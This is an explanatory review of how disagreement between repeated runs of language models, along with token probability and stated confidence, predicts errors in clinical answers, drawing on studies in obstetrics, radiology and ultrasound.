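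This version of the score can be high even when the runs agree completely, because it measures how evenly the probability is spread over the diagnoses, not how much the runs differ. If all ten runs list embolism, pneumonia and pericarditis, each diagnosis accounts for a third of the total and the score is 1, its maximum. Dividing by the number of clusters also removes information about how many there are, so the score is 1 both for two diagnoses with five votes each and for ten diagnoses with one vote each.

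### The 2024 evaluation

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge from Wikipedia), NQ-Open (real Google searches), SVAMP (elementary mathematics) and BioASQ (life sciences). They drew 400 test questions from each and used six models, all now dated: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B. The models answered in full sentences. They were not given the reference passages that some sets provide, because with those passages they made too few mistakes to study. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

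| Method | What it measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "true" when it sees its answer beside other sampled answers | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread over exact texts, from token probabilities | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A prediction of correctness from the model's internal state, learned from solved examples | 0.687 |

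Semantic entropy and naive entropy start from the same sampled answers, but semantic entropy groups them by meaning, which raised the AUROC by about 0.10. The advantage was steady across model families, with semantic entropy scoring between 0.78 and 0.81 for each. P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller for current models. The averages combine biomedical questions with trivia and arithmetic, so they do not show how well the method works in medicine.

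One biomedical question was about the function of STARD10, a protein that carries lipids. LLaMA 2 70B linked it to the cell's internal skeleton in one run, to cell division in another and to lipid metabolism in a third. These answers have different meanings, so they formed separate clusters and the entropy was high.

The formula also shows why Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model repeats in every run. If all ten runs recommend the same wrong dose, they form one cluster with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0.

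### When do two medical answers mean the same?

Clustering can go wrong in two ways. A false split puts equivalent answers in different clusters, which raises the entropy and sends a clinician a case that doesn't need review. A false merge puts different answers in one cluster and hides a real disagreement.

Synonyms and abbreviations can cause false splits. If three of the six embolism runs wrote "pulmonary embolism", the other three wrote "PE", and the entailment model didn't recognise the abbreviation, the clusters would contain 3, 3, 3 and 1 runs. The entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.31, and the vote would become a three-way tie instead of a win for embolism. Abbreviations can also cause false merges, because some have several meanings. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "ASA", which can mean aspirin or the American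 Society of Anesthesiologists' classification of patients before surgery.

The risk of clustering errors is greater with numbers. If five runs recommend 5 mg and five recommend 50 mg, the entropy should be 0.69. An entailment model that misses the extra zero would put all ten answers in one cluster, giving an entropy of 0. The model could also make the opposite mistake and treat 0.5 g and 500 mg as different doses.

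The available evidence suggests that the second mistake is more common. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2026) describes a system built on the open model SOLAR for a 2024 competition on clinical entailment, in which systems decided whether a statement followed from a clinical trial report. Its F1 score was 0.91 on statements whose numbers had been changed to contradict the report, but only 0.54 on statements that expressed the same numbers differently. The system performed poorly when a quantity appeared in different units. An ordinary program can fix part of this problem by converting doses to a common unit before the comparison.

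*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested models on questions about vital signs, such as blood pressure and heart rate. Abbreviations and missing units were the main causes of error, and errors were more frequent when both occurred together, as in the clinical shorthand "BP 120/70".

The strict rule also separates a general diagnosis from a more specific one. "Bacterial pneumonia" entails "pneumonia", but "pneumonia" doesn't entail "bacterial pneumonia", so the rule puts them in different clusters. If five runs give one answer and five give the other, the entropy is 0.69, although no run contradicts another. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem with a question about when a television service launched. Some runs gave the full date and others only the year, so the score wrongly indicated uncertainty.

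Another experiment used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. "Pneumonia" would then match both "bacterial pneumonia" and "viral pneumonia", although the bacterial and viral forms need different treatment. If the program read "pneumonia" first and compared the later answers only with that one, all three would form a single cluster with an entropy of 0. If it read "bacterial pneumonia" first, "viral pneumonia" would start a second cluster and the entropy would be 0.64.

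Even under the strict rule, the clusters can depend on the order of the answers when the entailment model makes mistakes. The model may classify A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. *Semantic Uncertainty* acknowledges that no single set of clusters is then correct, but reports that this caused no noticeable problem in practice. That finding came from inspecting answers to general questions, where equivalence was usually clear.

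A third option is to ask a language model to group all the answers at once, following written instructions. *Calibrated?* (2026) used this approach to study whether mentioning a patient's religion or sexual orientation changes medical answers. The model was told to group answers that share a core clinical idea, such as the same diagnosis, drug or drug class, even if they differ in level of detail. The paper notes that several groupings of the same answers may be valid, depending on the level of abstraction, and leaves extensive checking by human experts to future work.

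Such instructions could put two drugs from one class, or two doses of one drug, in the same cluster. That may be harmless if the question is what kind of treatment the patient needs, but not if the model is writing the prescription. The right clusters depend on the decision that follows, so a hospital would need to specify which differences matter before computing a score.

### Long plans that agree on most points

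A treatment plan contains many claims, and two plans entail each other only if they agree on all of them. Suppose ten runs each produce a plan with eight items. Seven items are the same in every plan, but each run gives a different date for the follow-up visit. No two plans are equivalent, so the entropy is 2.30, the same as for ten plans with nothing in common.

Farquhar and colleagues scored each claim in a long text separately. They tested this on short biographies that GPT-4 had written about 21 people with little online coverage. A language model divided the biographies into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false, and wrote six questions for each claim that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The researchers computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions to get the claim's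 score.

The questions keep the answers on the same topic. If GPT-4 had only rewritten each sentence, one version might have described the person's family and another the person's profession, and the change of topic would have raised the uncertainty score. The discrete version of semantic entropy identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true. Poorly targeted questions were the main source of error.

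For the eight-item plan, this method would give the follow-up date a high score and the other seven items low scores, so the clinician would know to check the date. But it needs 18 new answers for each item, or 144 for the plan. It also scores each item separately, so it could miss a dangerous interaction between two drugs that are safe on their own. Voting on each drug separately has a similar problem, because it can produce a plan that no run proposed.

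### How often the clusters are wrong

The most direct clinical evidence comes from *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o answered exam questions in obstetrics and gynaecology ten times each, and three specialists checked how the answers to 105 of them were clustered by meaning. Clustering fully succeeded for only 30% of these questions, with all the answers in each cluster sharing a meaning that no other cluster had.

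That standard is strict, because one mistake among ten answers counts as failure. If clustering a question took 20 independent comparisons and the entailment model got each one right 94% of the time, it would cluster only 29% of questions correctly. So a 30% success rate is compatible with a fairly low error rate per comparison. Small mistakes can also leave the score useful. If the program wrongly grouped the pericarditis run with the pneumonia runs, the entropy for the chest-pain patient would fall from 0.90 to 0.67, which would still indicate disagreement. In the women's health study, the scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones despite the faulty clusters.

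The same study used an automatic entailment test to grade answers against the official ones, and these grades too differed from the specialists' judgement. Among questions whose answers formed two clusters, the test accepted the most frequent answer in 32% of cases and the specialists in 11%. Among questions with a single cluster, the test was slightly stricter, accepting 86% against the specialists' 90%.

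Measurements outside medicine give a rough idea of the error rate for individual pairs. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), a small entailment model grouped short answers to trivia questions, and 8% of the 200 merged pairs checked were clearly wrong. Using the entailment model instead of exact matching lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points, so a plain text comparison may work better for very short answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a language model's clusters with those of a human rater, also on non-medical text. Agreement was between 0.71 and 0.86 on several measures, where 1 is a perfect match.

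Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) report a much more pessimistic result in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. They gave six models, including o3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, short clinical texts and asked whether a statement followed from each. Average accuracy was 25%, and only 4% on items that combined a drug, a dose and a patient's condition. One item described a woman with severe kidney disease taking a dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, that is dangerous for such patients. The statement claimed that the treatment would protect her kidneys. The correct label was "contradiction", but one response chose "neutral". When asked directly whether facts of this kind were true, the models were right 92% of the time.

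These figures probably make clustering look harder than it is. Deciding whether two runs recommend the same dose doesn't require knowing whether the dose suits the patient. Confusing "neutral" with "contradiction" has no effect under the strict rule, because either label puts the two answers in separate clusters. The benchmark is also small, with ten examples for each of its four tasks.

Medical systems often use general-purpose models for the entailment test. *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) uses DeBERTa-Large-MNLI, a small model trained on everyday sentences. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* uses GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, each to check whether its own answers match. A model that can't identify two medical terms as synonyms may use both in its answers and then fail to group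 those answers together.

### Giving more weight to the words that matter

Word-sequence entropy gives more weight to the words that carry the answer and does not use clusters. In *Word-Sequence Entropy*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sentence that names "mother-to-child transmission" as the main way children become infected with HIV-1. If the question was how children become infected, that phrase contains the answer and the rest of the sentence mostly repeats the question. They found that words with little bearing on the meaning accounted for most of the measured uncertainty in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's answers to medical entrance exam questions.

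The program finds the important words by deleting each word in turn and measuring how similar the shortened answer is to the original. It measures similarity with two language models and keeps the lower value. A word's relevance is one minus that value. The program then multiplies each word's relevance by its uncertainty, which is −ln of its token probability, and adds up the products over the whole answer.

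Suppose an answer contains the word "recommended", which the model gave a probability of 0.3, and the dose "5", which it gave 0.5. Their uncertainties are 1.20 and 0.69, so the dose accounts for 37% of the total. If deleting "recommended" hardly changes the meaning (relevance 0.05) and deleting "5" changes it a great deal (relevance 0.9), multiplying each uncertainty by its relevance gives 0.06 and 0.62, and the dose then accounts for 91%.

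A second step compares whole answers. An answer that closely resembles those from the other runs gets a lower uncertainty score, and the final score is the average over all runs.

Wang, Duan and colleagues tested the method on seven open models with 7 billion parameters each, all now dated. Each model answered every question five times at temperature 0.5. The average AUROCs were as follows:

| Question set | Semantic entropy | Word-sequence entropy |
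|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| MedQA | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| MedMCQA | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| PubMedQA | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| MedQuAD | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| All five | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Word-sequence entropy did better on every dataset, but on MedQA and MedMCQA neither score was much better than guessing. The team also used word-sequence entropy to choose the sampled answer with the lowest uncertainty, instead of the answer the model generates by picking the most probable token at every step. They report that this improved Zephyr-7B-Alpha's accuracy on COVID-QA by 6.36%.

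The team's marking method makes these results hard to interpret. In the main comparison, an answer counted as correct if a language model rated its similarity to the reference above 0.5. An answer with the right drug and the wrong dose could easily pass, and an uncertainty score that flagged it would then get a lower AUROC. The weights also depend on similarity models, and the team notes that neither was trained specifically for medicine. If such a model rates "give 50 mg" and "give mg" as nearly the same, the dose gets a low weight, however unsure the answering model was about it.

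## How well does disagreement predict error in clinical questions?

Disagreement between runs predicts error moderately well in some medical tests and hardly at all in others. On examination questions and ultrasound cases, its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.79, depending on the model and the task. Discarding the answers with the most disagreement makes the remaining ones more accurate but also discards many correct answers. The newest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025, so the figures may not hold for later models.

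### Examination questions in women's health

Penny-Dimri and colleagues took their questions from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions come from a private database, so they were probably not in GPT-4o's training data. The team removed the answer options and rewrote each question to require a short free-text answer. They kept 1,080 questions that tested factual knowledge and 590 that tested clinical reasoning. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o answered each question ten times at temperature 1.

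The study compared semantic entropy with perplexity, a measure of how unsure the model was about the words of a single answer. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average probability of the answer's tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has 0.9, it is 1.11.

| Questions | Accuracy | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
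| All | 50% | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Part One of the exam (mostly knowledge) | 58% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Part Two of the exam (mostly reasoning) | 43% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Factual knowledge | 56% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Clinical reasoning | 39% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Answers under 15 characters | 88% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Answers over 60 characters | 36% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| All, at temperature 0.2 | 51% | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy beat perplexity in every comparison. The discrete version, which uses only counts of runs, did almost as well on the full set, with an AUROC of 0.75.

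The study gives no clear evidence that semantic entropy works better for knowledge than for reasoning. Semantic entropy did slightly better on Part One than on Part Two, but it did slightly better on reasoning when a language model sorted the questions by type. Neither difference was statistically significant. The high value for very short answers is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 0.74 to 1.00.

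Temperature had a clearer effect. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 left accuracy unchanged but reduced the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.75 to 0.67. At a low temperature, a model gives the same answer in nearly every run even if that answer is only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so disagreement between runs reveals less about the model's uncertainty. A hospital that sets a low temperature to keep answers stable therefore makes disagreement less useful for detecting errors.

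One scoring rule probably made semantic entropy look a little better than it is. When two or more clusters tied for the largest, the team counted the question as wrong. A question that produced ten answers with ten different meanings was therefore always counted as wrong, even if one of the answers was right. The rule makes sense for a vote, since a tie has no winner, but it guarantees that some high-entropy questions count as errors. Perplexity did not benefit from this rule because it always selects one answer.

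The specialists who checked the clusters for 105 questions also graded the answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 against their grades, compared with 0.57 for perplexity. Penny-Dimri and colleagues conclude that the automatic grading had understated how well semantic entropy works.

However, the specialists' judgements are hard to reconcile with one another. When all ten answers formed one cluster, the specialists accepted the cluster as correct in 90% of cases but its lowest-perplexity answer in only 57%. With two or more clusters, they accepted the lowest-perplexity answer more often (11% to 50% of cases, depending on the number of clusters) than the largest cluster (at most 11%).

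The program made clustering mistakes on most questions, so the specialists may have rejected clusters because they mixed several meanings. If so, some questions with several clusters counted as errors because the clustering had failed, and the 0.97 is too high. The 0.76 from the full set is a safer estimate.

### Filtering answers about radiology images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* measured how accurate the answers become once the doubtful ones are removed, which AUROC doesn't show. It used 706 questions about medical images. 500 came from a public test with equal numbers of questions about the imaging method, the plane of the image, the organ and the abnormality. The other 206 asked for a diagnosis from a clinical image, and four radiologists had agreed on the right answer.

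GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version) answered every question 15 times at temperature 1. The researchers computed discrete semantic entropy from those answers and discarded questions whose entropy was above a threshold. They measured accuracy using a separate answer to each question at temperature 0.1. A trained medical student checked these answers, and radiologists decided the uncertain cases.

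| Model | Entropy threshold | Questions kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 706 (100%) | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 499 (71%) | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 334 (47%) | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 706 (100%) | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 626 (89%) | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 499 (71%) | 68.3% |

The paper prints 62.9% instead of 65.9% and 63.8% instead of 68.3%. Both printed values conflict with its subgroup results and the gains it reports.

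Even the strict threshold allows substantial disagreement. The researchers used base-10 logarithms, so 0.3 corresponds to 0.69 nats, almost exactly the entropy of an even split between two answers. With 15 runs, the filter accepts a question with a nine-to-six split between two answers and rejects one with an eight-to-seven split.

For GPT-4o, the strict filter removed 372 questions. Based on the published percentages, the model had answered about 110 of these correctly and about 79 of the remaining 334 incorrectly. The filter therefore removed about 77% of the wrong answers and 30% of the correct ones.

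Most of the improvement came from removing difficult kinds of question. GPT-4o answered 82% of the questions about the imaging method correctly but only 14% of those about abnormalities. The strict filter kept 114 of the 125 questions about the method and 11 of the 125 about abnormalities. If it had kept the same number of questions of each kind but chosen them at random, GPT-4o's accuracy would still have risen from 52% to about 69%. Only the last seven points, to 76%, came from separating right answers from wrong ones within each kind of question. By the same calculation, about 9.5 of GPT-4.1's 13.5 points came from the change in the mix of questions.

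A hospital could get much of the filter's benefit with a simple rule, such as not asking the model about abnormalities. The filter helped least on these questions, where a radiologist would most want help. After filtering, GPT-4o answered four of the 11 remaining abnormality questions correctly. GPT-4.1 answered three of 31 correctly, a slightly lower rate than before filtering.

The images were also easier than those in routine work. For multi-slice scans, someone had already selected the most informative slice by hand. The researchers call their results a proof of concept and say the models are not ready to interpret images on their own.

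### Ultrasound cases and newer models

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, published in June 2026, tested more recent models on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had images, a short clinical description and five possible answers. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o answered each case 20 times at temperature 1.

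The majority vote was correct in 68 cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 64 for GPT-5, 52 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 44 for GPT-4o. Compared with using each model's first answer, voting raised Claude's total from 46 to 52, the only significant change in accuracy, and lowered Gemini's from 70 to 68. In the median case, 59% of the people who took the quiz, mainly radiologists and trainees, chose the right answer.

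The researchers compared three scores based on the 20 runs. The simplest was vote share, and the second was an entropy score, 1 − *H*/log₂ 5, where *H* is the entropy of the answers in bits and 5 is the number of options. This score is 1 when all the runs agree and 0 when they divide evenly among the five options. If three runs out of five choose A and two choose B, it is 0.58. Like semantic entropy, it also reflects how the minority runs divide.

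The third score was a hybrid of vote share and stated confidence, the percentage the model reports when asked how sure it is. A program multiplies each answer's share of the runs by the average confidence stated in those runs, and the highest product becomes the score. Suppose the six embolism runs for the chest-pain patient stated an average confidence of 80%, and three pneumonia runs averaged 70%. Embolism would score 0.6 × 80 = 48 and pneumonia 0.3 × 70 = 21, so the hybrid score for the case would be 48.

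| Model | Vote share: AUROC (95% interval) | Entropy score: AUROC | Hybrid: AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.79 (0.68–0.90) | 0.78 | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) |
| GPT-5 | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.76 | 0.77 (0.67–0.87) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.67 (0.56–0.78) | 0.67 | 0.68 (0.57–0.79) |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 (0.46–0.69) | 0.58 | 0.63 (0.51–0.75) |

For GPT-4o, the interval for vote share's AUROC includes 0.5, so vote share may predict its errors no better than chance. The intervals for the other models are also wide, because the 94 cases contain few errors. Gemini's majority vote was wrong in only 26 cases. The true AUROC for Gemini could plausibly be below 0.7 or close to 0.9, and the data do not reliably show that vote share works better for Gemini than for GPT-5.

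The hybrid had a higher AUROC than vote share for every model, by 0.01 to 0.05, probably because vote share often gives many cases the same value. When a model's 20 runs all agree in each of two cases, vote share is 1.0 in both, but the hybrid can still rank one below the other if the model stated less confidence in it. However, the gain is smaller than the uncertainty in the data, and the researchers devised the hybrid after collecting their results and tested it on the same 94 cases. They say it needs testing on new cases.

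Vote share was poorly calibrated. Expected calibration error groups cases by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For vote share, this error was 0.17 for Gemini, 0.21 for GPT-5, 0.30 for Claude and 0.41 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's vote shares were therefore about 41 percentage points away from its actual accuracy on average. The hybrid reduced GPT-5's error to 0.10, partly because GPT-5's vote shares were too high and multiplying them by a percentage can only lower them.

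How well disagreement predicts GPT-4o's errors varies between studies. Disagreement among its answers predicted error with an AUROC of 0.76 in women's health but only 0.58 on the ultrasound cases. The studies differed in model version, question form and use of images, so the cause is uncertain. On the ultrasound cases, GPT-4o was right far less often than Gemini, but its runs agreed with one another nearly as often, so many of its errors must have recurred from run to run. A hospital can't assume that a disagreement score tested on one clinical task will work on another, even with the same model.

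### What an AUROC near 0.75 means for one patient

An AUROC of 0.75 means that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one about three times in four. A doctor treating one patient wants to know how likely one particular answer is to be wrong. That depends on how often the model is wrong overall, which the AUROC does not measure.

Suppose a hospital flags every case above a certain disagreement score, and this flags 75% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. A score with only two levels, flagged and unflagged, would then have an AUROC of 0.75. GPT-4o's strict filter in the radiology study was similar, flagging 77% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. The table applies the hypothetical flag to 1,000 patients.

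| Accuracy of the model before flagging | Patients flagged | Wrong among the flagged | Wrong among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 375 (75%) | 125 (25%) |
| 80% | 350 | 150 (43%) | 50 (8%) |
| 96% | 270 | 30 (11%) | 10 (1%) |

If the model is right 80% of the time, the chance that the chest-pain patient's diagnosis is wrong is 20% before checking for a flag and 43% if there is one. A flagged diagnosis is still more likely right than wrong, but a doctor would have good reason to check it. Without a flag, the chance of error is 8%, which may still be too high for a patient who might have a clot in the lung.

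When a model is right 96% of the time, answers flagged for disagreement are wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 4% for all answers. About nine flags in ten are therefore false alarms, and a clinician who keeps finding nothing wrong may stop paying attention to them. Unflagged answers are usually right mainly because the model was already accurate.

A real disagreement score has more than two levels, so it can be more informative in extreme cases. Ten runs with ten different diagnoses are a stronger warning than a seven-to-three split, even if both exceed the threshold. Scores in the middle of the range give little information. The table also assumes that the AUROC stays at 0.75 as the model improves. That may be optimistic, because improvement may mostly remove the errors that vary between runs and leave the ones the model repeats.

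### A study that found no link with accuracy

One large study seems to contradict these results. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and the small open model Llama 3.2-1B on 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 real cases of patients with rare diseases. The study used five prompts, each asking for a different style of diagnostic reasoning. Each model answered every question and case 100 times with each prompt at temperature 0.5, producing 912,000 outputs in total.

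The link between repeatability and accuracy was tested only for ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions. For four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between cases the model diagnosed correctly and those it did not. The exception was a prompt that asked the model to reason intuitively from symptoms, signs and laboratory results.

The study's semantic repeatability score measured how similar the model's complete outputs were in meaning, including both reasoning and conclusion, rather than whether they agreed on the diagnosis. A program converted each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of embeddings, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and averaged the results.

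Suppose two runs on the chest-pain patient both describe his symptoms and discuss embolism, pneumonia and pericarditis, but choose different diagnoses in the last line. Their similarity will be high because most of the text has the same content. Two runs that reach the same diagnosis by different arguments could get a lower score. Rescaling cosine similarity from between -1 and 1 to between 0 and 1 also halves the differences between scores, so 0.90 becomes 0.95 and 0.80 becomes 0.90.

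The second score, internal repeatability, measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over each output and then over the 100 runs. It doesn't compare the runs with each other. The spread can be wide because the reasoning could be phrased in many ways, even when the model puts most of its probability on one diagnosis. Internal repeatability was the score that rose with accuracy under the intuitive prompt.

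The accuracy labels are another problem. They came from an earlier study in which physicians marked ChatGPT-4's answers to the same questions, not from the 100 new runs. If the model gave a wrong diagnosis in the earlier study, the case counted as misdiagnosed even if most of the new runs were right. Such mismatches would make any real link between disagreement and error look weaker.

The rare-disease cases suggest that the semantic score does not follow difficulty closely. Shyr and colleagues report that outputs varied less for these patients than for standard exam questions, even though many of the patients had remained undiagnosed after extensive testing. They suggest the longer, more detailed case descriptions may be part of the reason. This is plausible because a model that repeats many details from a long description produces similar text each time, whatever it concludes.

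The study is therefore good evidence against using the similarity of whole outputs as a warning of error. It does not show whether vote share or semantic entropy, computed from the final diagnoses of the same 100 runs, would have predicted the mistakes.

### Why correct answers also scatter

Runs can disagree because the patient's notes fit more than one diagnosis, even when the model has no gaps in its knowledge. Suppose that among all patients with the same notes as the chest-pain patient, 60% turn out to have an embolism, 30% pneumonia and 10% pericarditis. If ten runs of a model split six, three and one across these diagnoses, they match the true odds. Even a model with perfect medical knowledge could not reduce this disagreement without misstating the odds, unless it had more information about the patient. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from the input aleatoric, and uncertainty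 that comes from gaps in the model's knowledge epistemic.

Patients often leave out facts that a safe answer depends on. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen for pain without mentioning their medical history or the kind of pain. One run might produce a yes and another a warning about kidney disease or a stomach ulcer. Either answer could be reasonable for some patients who ask this question.

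The team had a language model make clear questions from three medical question sets vague by removing clinical details, replacing specific descriptions with general ones, or adding mild contradictions. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were less accurate on the vague versions.

Semantic entropy was almost useless for telling the vague questions from the clear ones, with an AUROC for this task between 0.45 and 0.62 across the models and question sets. This is probably partly because a model may fill in a missing detail the same way every time, for instance by assuming that the patient is a healthy adult, so its runs agree although the question was incomplete. Clear questions can also produce disagreement when they are difficult. Semantic entropy therefore doesn't show whether the model had enough information.

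Liu and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to estimate how vague a question is before the model answers it. The classifier uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading the question. It separated vague questions from clear ones with AUROCs between 0.89 and almost 1. It may partly be recognising the style of the rewritten questions, since the same procedure produced the vague questions for both training and testing.

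When the classifier flagged a vague question, the researchers replaced it with the original clear version, as if the patient had supplied the missing details. Accuracy on the vague test questions rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points. This is a best case, because a real patient may not know the missing details or may answer a follow-up question vaguely too. The method also needs access to the model's internal activations, which commercial services usually don't provide.

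The text of the answers may reveal why they differ, even when the disagreement score doesn't. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, collected ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. They then gave each question and its answers to a second model, o1-mini, and asked whether the disagreement came from an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. If the model identified a gap, it also had to name the missing fact.

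Two of their examples show how similar scores can have different causes. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes answered Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen. Both answers are right because Meighen succeeded Borden in July of that year, so the question needs a more specific date. On a question about a flashlight, five answers began with electrical energy and five with the chemical energy stored in the battery. Only the chemical energy answers were right, and a more precise question would not have corrected the others.

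To check o1-mini's labels, the team clarified the questions and sampled new answers from Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both now dated. Disagreement fell sharply on questions o1-mini had labelled ambiguous and changed little on those it had attributed to missing knowledge. These were general questions, so the method still needs testing on clinical ones. In medicine, it could help a doctor decide what to do about a flagged case. For example, if the embolism answers all rest on an assumption of recent surgery and the pneumonia answers on an assumption of fever, the doctor can ask the patient about surgery and take his temperature.

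Runs can disagree on treatment questions even when the patient's record is complete, because several treatments may be acceptable. Suppose six runs recommend apixaban for the embolism and four recommend rivaroxaban, a similar drug. Guidelines accept either for many patients. The vote share is 0.6 and the entropy is 0.67 nats, and both would be the same if the runs had split six to four between a safe drug and a dangerous one. The same problem arose in the colorectal cancer cases of Krollmann and colleagues.

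Exam-based studies tend to hide this problem because they usually accept only one answer. If the official answer is apixaban and most runs recommend rivaroxaban, the automatic grader records an error, and the disagreement score is counted as having predicted it. In a clinic, the same score would cause a case to be referred to a doctor even though every recommendation was acceptable. Penny-Dimri and colleagues allowed for this in their expert check by asking the specialists whether an answer was correct but different from the official one. The risk of marking an acceptable answer wrong is probably greater when researchers remove the options from a multiple-choice question, because the options may have limited it to a single right answer.

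## Can a single answer give as good a warning?

A single answer can give as good a warning as repeated runs when the model only has to pick a letter from a list. For longer answers, the evidence mostly favours repeated runs. Token probability and stated confidence can each be obtained from one answer. Both require much less computation than ten runs, so repeated sampling is worthwhile for detecting errors only if disagreement between the answers detects them better.

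### Token probability

A model calculates the probability of each token as it writes, so using these probabilities as a warning needs no extra run, but many commercial services return only the text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 uncertainty methods but tests only 11 of them on GPT-4.1. The other 16 need token probabilities or other internal values. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) describes token probabilities as unavailable for the OpenAI models it tests, including GPT-4.1-mini, but *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) uses them for the same model. A hospital would have to check what its own service returns.

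A program must combine the probabilities of all the tokens into one score, often by averaging them. In a long answer, the average can stay high even when an important token has a low probability, because most of the tokens are routine wording. Suppose a model writes a 40-token treatment recommendation and assigns a probability of 0.5 to the dose and 0.98 to every other token. The average is 0.97. If the dose had a probability of 0.99, the average would only rise to 0.98.

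Even a short diagnosis can have this problem. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning, and wrote the name as five tokens starting with "Ant". The model gave "Ant" a low probability, but the rest of the name was then almost certain to follow. The average probability across the five tokens was 0.754, which looks fairly confident even though the answer was wrong.

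Token probability can also be low when the model would give the same diagnosis nearly every time. If it is equally likely to write "PE" or "pulmonary embolism", each version has a probability of about 0.5, although both mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this problem if the program puts both versions in one cluster.

On a multiple-choice question, a program can avoid both problems by using only the probability of the letter the model chose and ignoring the explanation around it.

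### Stated confidence

Stated confidence works with any service because it needs only text. In the usual two-step version, the model answers the question, then receives the question and its answer in a second request and rates its certainty from 0 to 100. The second reply is a single number, so it takes much less compute to generate than another full answer.

Models tend to state one of a few high confidence values, so many answers are tied. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It states 95% confidence for 70 answers, of which 60 are right, and 90% for the other 30, of which 20 are right. The AUROC is 0.63. A clinician who reviews all 30 answers marked 90% will find 10 of the 20 errors, but one with time for only 20 reviews can't tell which of the 30 to choose. Both percentages are also too high, since the accuracies are 86% and 67%. Combining stated confidence with vote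 share, as in the ultrasound study, can break some of the ties.

### Comparisons on written questions

An early comparison tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, all now dated. Physicians graded the models' free-text answers to diagnosis and treatment questions, and the agreement scores came from 15 runs per question. Testoni and Calixto later reused the study's confidence prompt. Each model's best agreement score had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.79 for diagnosis and between 0.56 and 0.75 for treatment. Token probability and stated confidence often stayed below 0.7. The exceptions were stated confidence for Llama 3 on diagnosis and token probability for Llama 2 on treatment, which did best in those cases.

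Calibration depended on how the program measured agreement. When GPT-4 counted how many of the 15 answers matched the most common one, the resulting confidence was fairly close to actual accuracy. When the program compared embeddings instead, nearly all the confidence values fell between 0.8 and 1, so they were poorly calibrated. Stated confidence was almost always too high.

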